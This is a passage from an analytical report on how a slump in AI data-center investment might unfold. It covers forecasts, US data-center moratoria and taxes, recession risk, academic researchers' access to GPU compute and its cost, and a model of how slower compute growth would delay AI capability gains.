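UBS and JPMorgan both forecast $1.4 trillion in 2027, but their growth rates differ because they count 2026 differently. Nearly all of these forecasts for 2028 would amount to a plateau, or close to one. The consensus still has hyperscalers' capex doubling to roughly $2 trillion by 2030, according to Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, though Apollo thinks slower growth will leave the spending more exposed to higher financing costs and political opposition. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027, to $957 billion (Asianet Newsable, *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*, 2026), but warns of large write-downs by 2030. Gartner's two forecasts are compatible because companies must buy equipment before they can write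 it down.

The investment bank Jefferies is more pessimistic. It concluded in early November that the AI capex cycle "may have peaked, or at least commenced a mid-cycle correction", according to ANI's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026). The four largest hyperscalers had just reported third-quarter capex of $202 billion, up 108% in a year, so Jefferies was basing its conclusion on credit markets rather than spending. It claimed more firmly that 2027 capex could fall short of the $1.04 trillion consensus. Capex could do so and still grow, since the four companies forecast a total of $720–740 billion for 2026.

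Eisman's late-November warning of a possible 30% fall is in the headline of the IBTimes UK article, which gives no date for the fall and no explanation of how he arrived at the number. A 30% fall from 2026's roughly $1 trillion would take spending to about $700 billion, which is still about 50% more than TrendForce's total for 2025. The same fall from the $1.4 trillion that UBS and JPMorgan expect in 2027 would take spending back to about the 2026 level.

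### Reasons to expect a short slump

UBS bases its optimism on customer demand. Oracle's cloud revenue grew 62% in the third quarter, up from 47% in the second, and cloud growth at Google and Microsoft also accelerated. Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity made a similar case in July, comparing the falls in chip shares to those of the late 1990s, when leading technology stocks repeatedly lost 20–30% and then recovered. The comparison is less reassuring than Timmer intends, because the last of those falls took years to reverse.

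Buyers should also return because chips last five years and need replacing much sooner than buildings. JPMorgan's strategists do not make this argument, but they expect spending to shift from buildings to hardware, with financing needs for GPUs reaching up to four times those for powered buildings by 2031. Owners can delay replacement, however. If they retired 5% of capacity a year instead of 15%, the lasting path would leave 177 units after three years, and the surplus would take longer to clear.

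Most of the spending comes from companies that are in no danger of bankruptcy. Peters expects 2027 to be the low point for hyperscalers' free cash flow and wants to buy their shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan’s Grace Peters Sees AI Handling 40% Of US Tasks By 2040* (2026). But their spare cash is shrinking. Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and UBS's Hong Kong analysts expect the sector's capex to exceed its operating cash flow for another two to three years. These companies are rich enough either to keep buying through a slump or to delay their purchases.

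Governments may also support AI spending. Michael Burry, who bets against AI shares, still expects the Trump administration to "pull out all the stops" to protect AI investment, because it sees AI as one of its greatest strengths. He thinks there will be limits, since the sums run to trillions and a rescue would encourage more reckless spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, gives a reason for support that would outlast any one administration. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026) that the second-best model may not be good enough for cybersecurity and espionage, so governments have reason to pay for frontier models even if consumers don't.

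### Reasons to expect a lasting one

Furman also makes the most careful case that larger models will bring weaker returns. As models improve, most customers will be content with much less than the best, just as most drivers don't need a racing car's top speed. Labs will then compete for a shrinking group of customers who need the best models. Switching between ChatGPT and Claude is also easy, so no lab has the hold over users that Facebook had. Chatham House made a different case in December 2025, writing that language models were reaching a plateau in performance, but they have improved greatly since then. Furman's argument can hold even if models keep improving, as long as most customers stop paying for the improvement.

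Cheap rivals make that more likely. Eisman said in October that a price war had probably begun. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost a tenth as much as the leading ones, and companies had started to question their AI bills, according to Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*. A price war threatens the labs' revenue more directly than it does chip demand, because open-weight models run on the same chips. McKeown says cheaper AI could increase Taiwan's and South Korea's chip sales through wider use, or reduce them by shrinking technology companies' budgets.

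Christopher Wood of Jefferies stresses the cost of capital. Bond investors want a higher premium to lend to Amazon, Alphabet and Meta than they did in October, and the yield on a $3.1 billion CoreWeave financing rose from 7.62% to 8.36%, NDTV Profit reports. A rise that small adds little to the break-even rent. Losing access to financing would matter more. In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing and a protracted bust. By July, investors were bidding for less than twice the bonds on offer, down from nearly five times in February, according to Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok. Many investors are still willing to put up money, though. Campden Wealth and the Royal Bank of Canada surveyed 155 family offices, which invest for rich families, and found that three quarters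 expected the bubble to burst within five years but almost none planned to reduce their exposure.

Two of the biggest Asian spenders have become more cautious. Alibaba said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers, and Tencent began to consider how efficiently it would spend on AI in 2028, according to China National Radio. JPMorgan's strategists thought such remarks might be an early sign of the wider slowdown.

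### Limits on data centers after the midterms

In July, New York became the first American state to halt construction of large data centers, for one year. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and approved nearly every moratorium, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Taiwan's stock market had its largest fall ever in points that week, which The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) attributes to uncertainty about American data center policy.

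The amount of planned capacity at risk depends on what counts as a threat. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governors or governors-elect have imposed or promised a pause, with 159 gigawatts of planned capacity. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), from the energy research firm Rystad Energy, counts every state that will have a Democratic governor from January. But Rystad expects developers to complete only 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027–2030, so many of the threatened projects would not have been built anyway.

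Texas lifted its own pause on permits on November 17, but the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new one from January 19. Rystad estimates that the new pause would delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasted until September 2027. If pauses continued for another year, more than 10 gigawatts would be delayed, and installed capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177, or 4% less. Pauses mostly affect projects that still need approval, which make up 16% of the planned capacity in Rystad's forecast. Slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028.

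Rules on grid connections may matter for longer. From January, Virginia will require data centers to commit to 14 years of payments and to put up as much as $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt. For a 200-megawatt campus, whose cost Van Nieuwerburgh put at $8.2 billion, the collateral could reach $300 million, less than 4% of the cost. A hyperscaler can easily afford this, but a developer with no tenant may not be able to, and Rystad expects such speculative projects to drop out.

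Congress could go further, but analysts expect deadlock while President Trump can veto bills, The National reports. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Of the winning congressional candidates Data Center Watch had classified by November 4, only 16% supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government, and another 62% favored regulation or conditions (*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026).

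Taxing data centers has support in both parties. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has proposed a 10% tax on their gross revenue, and several bills would stop the industry from deducting the full cost of equipment at once, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). If the 10% tax applied to chip rents, an owner who needs $2.24 an hour after the tax would have to charge $2.49, a larger increase than from adding 3.25 percentage points to the cost of capital. The effect would be much smaller if the tax applied only to the rent on the building.

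All these measures would restrict supply, so they would tend to raise rents for existing capacity. They could flatten American spending for a year or two, but they would cause a lasting downturn only if they spread to many more states, stayed in force through several elections, and stopped companies from building abroad.

### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or labs could also choose to slow AI down for safety reasons. In September, CBS News reported that calls for a slowdown from leading figures in the industry could hurt technology shares. Greg Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, distinguished this worry about controls on the technology from fear of a bubble, which concerns returns on investment.

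A limit on new data centers would raise rents by holding back supply, while a limit on training new models could lower them by holding back demand. Suppose training and research use 40% of compute and a pause keeps that use from growing, while demand for running finished models keeps growing by 65%. Total demand then grows by 39%. If capacity grows by 65% because chips keep arriving, rents fall by 16%. A pause that people expected to be permanent could reduce demand further, because fewer customers would plan for better models.

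A deliberate slowdown would last as long as the rule or agreement behind it, whereas a market slump would end when rents recovered. It could therefore last even if customers wanted more compute and lenders were willing to fund it, or end suddenly if the rule or agreement were dropped.

### Would falling investment cause a recession?

Estimates of how much the American economy depends on AI spending differ mainly because of how they treat imports. Jefferies attributes 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the year to September 2026 to AI investment, while Capital Economics puts the contribution for 2026 at about 0.3 points. Imported chips add nothing to GDP, and Furman estimates that about 75% of data center investment is imported, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Removing that share from the Jefferies figure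 leaves about 0.35 points, close to the Capital Economics estimate. Furman estimates the boom's contribution at 0.6 to 0.7 points.

On this basis, Furman argued in a Wall Street Journal analysis summarized by Flash.gr that a recession need not follow even if share prices fell sharply and data center construction stopped. In the discussion reported by IBTimes UK, the economist Paul Krugman added that lower spending would mostly affect Taiwan and South Korea. Both thought the main danger to the United States was that shareholders would feel poorer and spend less.

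Stephen Brown, chief North America economist at Capital Economics, estimates that rising share prices are adding about 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2026. A 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn this into a drag of 0.5 points, a one-point swing that Brown calls a sharp slowdown rather than a recession. Redwood's 10% fall in AI investment would subtract only about 0.1 points.

Others expect a recession if AI spending collapses. Van Nieuwerburgh said in August, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers", according to IBTimes UK. Eisman thinks a complete halt in AI spending or the bankruptcy of OpenAI would cause one immediately, though he predicts neither. Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* also forecasts a recession if an AI bubble bursts, but does not treat that as the most likely outcome.

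By a rough calculation, the two sides are close. AI capex is a little under 2% of American GDP, so a complete halt would remove about 0.5 points of domestic production and end the 0.35 points that rising investment was adding to growth. Subtracting Brown's full point for share prices as well lowers growth from 2.1% to about 0.25%. Furman is right that a halt would not automatically mean a recession, but even small job losses or slightly tighter credit could then cause one. If AI capex fell by 30% instead, growth would be about 0.6%, and most of the slowdown would come from share prices.

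Slok's comparison with earlier busts suggests the fall could be large. Slok expects cloud companies' capex to run at about 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, against 1.2% for telecommunications at its peak in 2000, and warns that a boom that grew by 0.85 percentage points a year could shrink as fast, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Shares 'Three Great Charts'*. The telecom bust led to the mildest US recession since the Second World War. The housing bust, which cut residential investment from 6.2% of GDP to 3.0%, led to a severe one. But housing investment is spent mostly at home, while most AI equipment is imported, so a given fall in AI capex should do less damage to the US economy than the same fall in housing investment.

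A recession could turn a short slump into a long one by weakening demand just as companies were due to increase their purchases. On the temporary path, purchases return to 80 in the second year. If a recession held demand growth to 20% a year, the rent on the $2.24 chip would fall to $1.91 after one year. It would fall to $1.61 after two if companies bought the 80 units, so few would place those orders. If purchases stayed at 56, capacity would reach 205 in the third year, and spending would still be 30% below its peak. Hyperscalers would also have less money to spend, because advertising and online retail suffer in recessions.

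Lower interest rates would help if AI capex slows, and Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) treats monetary policy as the main stabilizer. Jefferies thinks a credit-driven slowdown could make the Federal Reserve switch from raising rates to cutting them. Burry points out, however, that shares fell from 2000 to 2003 even though the Fed cut its rate from 6% to 1%. Krugman doubts that the White House and Congress could agree on a stimulus if a bust came within two years, while Furman thinks Trump might want to sign stimulus checks.

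Furman's biggest fear is that companies would use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent. That would hurt workers and could keep consumer spending weak for longer. It could also shorten the slump in AI investment, because companies that never rehired would need to buy more AI to do the work.

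## Who could do AI research if compute became cheaper

A slump that left chips idle would make them cheaper to rent, including for people who can afford very little compute today. How many of those people could then do AI research depends on what they want to study. Experiments on a finished model take thousands of GPU-hours, which a small grant would cover at $1 an hour. Training the most capable models takes hundreds of millions of GPU-hours, which only governments and rich companies could pay for at any likely price. The compute for many projects between these two sizes would become affordable, but researchers would also need staff, large linked clusters and a funder that had not cut back in the same slump.

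### Three projects at three rents

| Project | GPU-hours | Cost at $6 an hour | Cost at $3 | Cost at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of an existing open-weight model | 10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Training a mid-sized model (1,000 chips for 30 days) | 720,000 | $4.3 million | $2.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Training a frontier model (100,000 chips for 90 days) | 216 million | $1.3 billion | $650 million | $216 million |

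Short H100 rentals cost a little under $3 an hour in October 2026, and short H200 rentals cost about $6.50 in late November. A rent of $1 would be lower than any in SemiAnalysis's record, which begins in 2023. By the price rule with an elasticity of 0.5, the rent would fall from $3 to $1 within a year if capacity grew by 65% and demand shrank by 5%, which would be a severe demand shock. Rents on older chips could also fall to $1 more slowly without a slump, because once Nvidia's Rubin chips are plentiful, customers should pay only about $1 an hour for a chip a quarter as fast as a Rubin.

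Most published research resembles the cheapest project. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. About half dealt with running finished models, 36% with adapting them, and 13% with pre-training, which means training a model from scratch. Only the pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the others. The median paper used four GPUs, and the median project in a survey of authors took 123 days. Four GPUs would supply 11,800 GPU-hours in that time only if they ran day and night, so 10,000 GPU-hours is a generous allowance for a typical study. A student with no budget can't pay for that at any of the three rents. A university group with some grant money can afford $30,000, and at $10,000 it could repeat the experiment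 on several models. Start-ups and government labs can already pay $60,000.

Lower rent could make the most difference for the mid-sized run. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, analyzed spending at 146 American universities in the highest research category. The median university spent $14.9 million on computing research in fiscal year 2024, and the median in states that traditionally win few federal science grants was $6.1 million. At $6 an hour, the run would take 29% of a year's spending at the overall median and 71% at the median in those states. At $1, it would take 5% and 12%. A whole department could choose to pay for one run at that price, though a single professor probably couldn't. A start-up with venture funding could pay more easily, since $2.2 million is about 7% of a $33 million seed round like the one Ornn raised.

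No university could pay for the frontier run. But even at $6 an hour, it would cost only about an eighth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $1 an hour, it would cost less than the £250 million the UK put into the first stage of its AI supercomputers, so a determined government could afford it. Finding the machines would be harder, because the run needs 100,000 linked chips, twice as many as in the SpaceX cluster Anthropic may give up. The table's costs exclude failed runs, earlier experiments, data and salaries.

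### How much compute researchers have now

Many academics don't rent compute because they have no money for it. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on machines their institutions had bought, and the typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels, so people who were short of compute may have been more likely to answer.

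Averages also hide large differences in researchers' access to GPUs. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covers language processing researchers at universities and companies. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each and together accounted for 86% of all the GPUs in the survey.

Older evidence from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, is less gloomy. Academics in its survey spent less money on compute than industry researchers but reported similar levels of hardware use. Most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company. However, they were more likely than industry researchers to say that their compute needs were growing faster than their access. These answers are consistent if academics mostly choose projects that suit the machines they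 have.

The divide between companies and universities is clearest in model building. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Epoch AI curates the list of notable models, which favors record-setting and heavily cited systems, so it probably misses many of the small models that universities train. Allen and Taufer report that universities produced none of the notable models of 2024.

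Even a university with hundreds of GPUs may make researchers wait for them. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded activity on a university cluster of 319 GPUs every tenth of a second for ten days in the fall of 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several. Yet the cluster used only 29% of its computing power. Every job reserved whole GPUs, even though half the jobs used less than 5% of a chip's processing units on average. Users also estimated their jobs' running times poorly, which made scheduling harder. Chemists and chemical engineers took 61% of the reserved time and computer scientists 5%, so AI researchers at such a university compete for GPUs with researchers in other sciences.

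If a university paid $3 an hour per GPU and used 29% of the GPU's computing capacity, the equivalent of one fully used GPU-hour would cost more than $10. Doubling utilization by running several small jobs on each GPU would cut that cost as much as halving the rental price.

### What happened when rents fell from 2023 to 2025

The price of renting an H100 fell by more than half between late 2023 and October 2025. Universities did much more research on large models over those two years, but mostly with the same small number of GPUs as before, which suggests that rent was not the main barrier to larger experiments.

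In the data from Hao and colleagues, papers on large general-purpose models rose from 2% of all accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024, and universities led about 3.4 times as many of them as companies did. In each year, most projects still used one to eight GPUs. The release of open-weight models probably brought more people into the field than lower GPU rents did, because it let them study a capable model without training one. These papers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most.

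*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers the hardware described in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. The median setup grew about 1.7-fold a year, from 91 trillion operations a second to 1,248 trillion, the peak speed of four A100s. World AI capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so the typical paper used a shrinking share of it. In 2025, fewer than 12% of the papers that gave a GPU count reported using more than eight. The A100 was still the most common chip, although its successor, the H100, had been getting cheaper to rent for two years. Papers with company authors reported about 85% more computing power than other papers on the same topic from the same year and conference.

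These figures probably understate what researchers used. Only 39% of the papers that Chen and colleagues studied gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues were able to compare some authors' own figures with their papers, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than they reported. Incomplete reporting could hide some growth, but probably not a broad move to clusters of hundreds of GPUs.

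Ownership of AI compute became more concentrated as rental prices fell. Five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

This period has a serious weakness as a test of the effect of cheap compute, because most academics had no cloud budget and so weren't paying the rents that fell. It is better evidence of what researchers do when rents are low but they have no extra money, as might happen in a slump, than of what they would do with low rents and money to spend.

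### Free compute from governments

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to widen access to AI research. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with computers, data and models supplied by federal agencies, universities and companies. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*), or about seven per state each year.

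In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The center will build a portal, help users and coordinate the organizations that supply computers. Senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to make NAIRR permanent, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, but NAIRR still had no permanent status in September, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

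Another NSF program depends even more on partners. It will spend about $100 million on up to ten regional hubs, each receiving $4–12 million over five years, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). NSF will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, while states, universities, companies and foundations contribute the computers. A slump that cut state tax revenue and corporate giving could leave hubs short of computers.

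Shared machines also tend to serve universities that are already strong in research. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at universities in the top research category made up 71% of users of NSF's national computers from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. NSF's award for the system that allocates time on these computers ends in 2027.

The UK offers compute by the GPU-hour, so it is easy to compare with the three projects. Its AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make it twenty times larger by 2030, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. UKRI, the government's research funding agency, has run two competitive calls, and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* also lists three ways to apply. Start-ups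 backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can get time too, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

| UK scheme | Free GPU-hours per project | The same hours at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for any UK researcher | Up to 10,000 | Up to $30,000 |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized organizations | Up to 20,000 | Up to $60,000 |
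| Smaller competitive call | 50,000–150,000 | $150,000–450,000 |
| Larger competitive call | 200,000–1 million | $0.6–3 million |
| AI Open Access, for priority sciences | 50,000–1.4 million | $0.15–4.2 million |
| Sovereign AI fund, for start-ups | Up to 1 million | Up to $3 million |

A British researcher can therefore already do the small study for free, and a strong team can win enough time to train a mid-sized model. But the larger call had only 8 million GPU-hours to share, enough for 8 to 40 projects. That total is less than 4% of the frontier run. UKRI also gives no money with the hours, so applicants must already have people to do the work.

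These researchers pay nothing for compute, so a fall in rents would not affect them directly. It would let a government offer them more, since eight million GPU-hours cost $24 million to rent at $3 an hour and $8 million at $1. The British machines are already built, though, so taxpayers would gain only when the government bought more.

In Germany, access to compute depends on the university. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counts 15 academic clusters built around GPUs. Across academic clusters of all kinds, 12 require most users to submit a proposal for peer review and nine accept a simple request, a difference that matters to students with thesis deadlines.

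An Austrian digital humanities project shows how much work it takes to make GPUs usable for researchers. According to *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026), its users wanted a working model at a web address, or a notebook with a GPU already attached. The staff in Graz had to build the software for logging in, requesting GPU time and running models.

Some governments are also trying to reduce how much compute research needs. In June UKRI announced £60 million for two university-led labs. One will work on open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other on ways for AI to learn without huge central clusters.

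### Lower rents, smaller budgets

Optimists expect a crash to be good for research. A commenter on the online forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that compute would stay cheap for at least the three years that the GPUs last. The commenter also expects that researchers would no longer have to release products for investors, and that some would use the time to invent designs that need less compute. The same commenter quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which argued that falling GPU prices would hurt investors but help start-up founders.

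Small customers would get more flexible contracts as well as lower prices. Tunguz reports that during the shortage of spring 2026, CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. A university group can't sign a three-year lease for a four-month project. Owners with idle chips would be more willing to rent out a few of them for a few weeks.

But large labs can buy more at the lower price too. If the rent for a GPU-hour falls from $3 to $1, a university group with $30,000 to spend can buy 20,000 more GPU-hours, and a lab that spends $10 billion a quarter, as Anthropic does, can buy almost 7 billion more. The ratio between them stays the same unless their budgets change. The contributor to the forum discussion also concedes that cheap compute would help the big labs, which could cut back on training and serve their customers at lower cost until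 investors returned.

Frontier labs have agreed to buy much of their compute years ahead, so a group that rents by the hour could benefit from lower prices before they do. That advantage would last only until the labs renegotiated or their contracts ran out. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, and it expects them to use a much larger share of that total within a few years.

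Lower rents don't help a research group whose budget falls by the same proportion. If the hourly rent drops from $3 to $1 and a group's grant money drops by two thirds, the group can buy the same number of hours as before. Academic funding was already tight before any slump. NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but the number of new grants fell by about 20% and the share of applications that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. In the latest year of their data, research spending jumped at the best-funded computing departments and stayed nearly flat at the poorest. Start-ups would have a similar problem, because the venture investors who fund them would have lost money on AI.

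Companies might donate more compute or stop donating it. More than 25 companies have taken part in the NAIRR pilot. While chips are scarce, a cloud company that gives away a GPU-hour loses the rent it could have charged. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, the company loses only the running cost, about 36 cents in the earlier example, so donating the 10,000 hours for a small study would cost about $3,600. But companies that are cutting costs may end their donation programs, and the neoclouds most likely to have idle chips would be struggling to repay their loans.

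Staff already cost more than chips in many projects. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project had four contributors. If each costs $5,000 a month and the project lasts four months, staff cost $80,000. Renting four GPUs continuously for those four months adds about $35,000 at $3 per GPU-hour or $12,000 at $1, so the lower rent cuts the total cost by only about a fifth.

American universities were also finding it harder to recruit. A 2025 column in Communications of the ACM noted that some AI researchers were negotiating pay packages of $250 million, and it cited a forecast that international enrollment at American universities would fall 15% that autumn. International students are the majority in about 90% of American graduate programs in computer science and engineering. A slump could help universities hire, since some of the experienced people laid off by labs might accept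 a university salary.

Cheaper chips would not give researchers full access to the strongest models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, notes that academics can use such models only through a paid interface. They can send questions and read the answers but can't examine the model itself, which rules out some kinds of research. Some students and academic partners use company clusters with up to tens of thousands of GPUs, but they can't always publish the results. Companies have since become more secretive about how they build models. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its newest model to about forty organizations, according to Tunguz, who cites both scarce capacity and security as reasons. A slump would remove the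 capacity shortage but not the security concerns.

The mid-sized run also needs 1,000 chips linked together, and large clusters may not fall in price as much as single chips. The clearest price cuts of November 2026 were for small clusters.

Better access may also matter less for good research than the surveys suggest. Chen and colleagues compared the GPUs that papers reported with the citations they received. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by computing power had at least 84% of the reported power but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for year, conference, topic and team size, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentage points higher. If the rent fell from $6 to $1, a group could rent six times as much compute for the same money, which would raise its papers' ranking by under 3 points if more compute caused more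 citations. The comparison leaves out projects that researchers never started because they had no chips, and those are the ones that cheap compute would add.

### Who would own the chips after a shake-out

A bust would probably leave fewer companies selling compute. If hyperscalers bought a third of the compute they did not own at the end of 2025, their share would rise from 71% to about 81%. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent compute, are reportedly interested in owning chips as well, according to Epoch AI. They would bid for the same equipment if they had the cash.

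If the neoclouds closed, researchers would lose some of the cheapest compute on the market. A group that had to rent from a hyperscaler instead could pay twice as much, even while the average rent was falling, unless the hyperscalers cut their prices to keep their machines in use.

Whether they would lower them depends on how large a single owner becomes. An owner with a big enough share can gain by switching chips off, because the rent on its remaining chips goes up. Suppose it owns a share s of the rental market, the rent is p, the running cost is c and the elasticity is e. If it switches off 1% of all chips on the market, it loses the rent on them, saves their running cost, and earns about 1/e percent more on the rest. It comes out ahead if:

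s / e > 1 − c/p

If compute rents for $1.18 and costs 36 cents to run, an owner facing a demand elasticity of 0.5 would need more than about 35% of the market to profit from idling chips to raise rents. At an elasticity of 1, it would need about 70%. The five hyperscalers held an average of 14% each of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so competition should keep rents low after a bust. The risk of owners withholding compute is greater in parts of the market with few suppliers, such as large linked clusters.

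When a neocloud fails, lenders who take over its chips will want to sell them quickly, and universities, research institutes or governments could also buy some. The buyers would need powered and cooled rooms, which many universities already have on a small scale. The University of Paderborn and the Fulda University of Applied Sciences use decommissioned systems for teaching, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany*.

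### How long rents would have to stay low

Universities respond slowly to cheaper compute. The UK published its compute plan in July 2025 and announced £76 million for four new university systems, which should be running by 2026–27, with staff funded until 2031, according to Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*. The Austrian humanities project runs from 2023 to 2026, and a doctorate in the United States commonly takes five years or more, so a professor who plans a research program around cheap compute needs it to stay cheap for about that long. Expanding an existing site can be much quicker. In January 2026 the UK government put £36 million into making Cambridge's share of the AI Research Resource six times larger and expected the new chips to start running in the spring, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*.

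A temporary downturn would therefore mostly help people who are ready to start. A start-up with money in the bank or an established group with an unspent grant could rent chips within days. Public funding that is awarded quickly also tends to go to applicants who are already prepared. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science with a first deadline about six weeks away, which Allen and Taufer think may favor institutions with teams and partnerships already in place. The savings could also be small. In the earlier example of a temporary downturn with slower demand, rents fall by only 15%. From a starting rent of $3, that would cut the cost of the mid-sized training run from $2.2 million to $1.8 million, which would bring in few new researchers.

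After several years of low rental prices, universities could include compute in their grants, hire engineers and buy used machines. Governments could do more, for example by signing multi-year rental contracts with owners who need a steady income. But by then the chips would be ageing. More than half of those in place at the start might be gone within five years, so a doctoral student who joined in the first year might finish on scarcer and slower machines.

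A lasting downturn could also make compute more expensive. If construction bans or closed debt markets caused the downturn while demand for compute kept growing, rents could nearly double in three years, as in the earlier example. The mid-sized run would then cost about $4.1 million instead of $2.2 million, and researchers with small budgets would be worse off than before the slump.

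## What a slump would do to frontier progress and to safety research

Frontier AI companies have improved their models partly by using several times more compute each year, so a slump that slowed compute growth should also slow progress, though nobody knows by how much. In one model, the delay for a demanding milestone is seven years, but that model leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which grew quickly in 2026. A longer delay would give safety researchers more time, but their funding and public support could shrink during the slump.

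### How compute growth becomes progress

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task a model can finish at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

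From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of what would happen to the horizon if compute grew more slowly. In their model, C is the compute a lab uses to train an AI system, and A measures how good its algorithms are. If new methods let the lab train an equally capable system with a third of the compute, A has tripled. The horizon depends on the product A × C, so:

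growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means doublings per year, and γ is the number of horizon doublings a lab gets from one doubling of A × C.

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute as well. If E is the compute spent on experiments, a standard equation from the economics of innovation gives the speed of improvement:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

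The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When growth is steady this ratio can't change, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast, which means that λ × growth of E = β × growth of A. Algorithms therefore improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. If a lab also divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow as fast as its total, and:

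growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Because horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that horizon growth equals compute growth times a constant. Halving compute growth would then halve horizon growth. The estimates they use, about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, put the constant at about 0.89. A lab's horizon would double about every seven months if its compute quadrupled every year, but would take almost 14 months to double if its compute only doubled every year.

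### A test on open models and a seven-year delay

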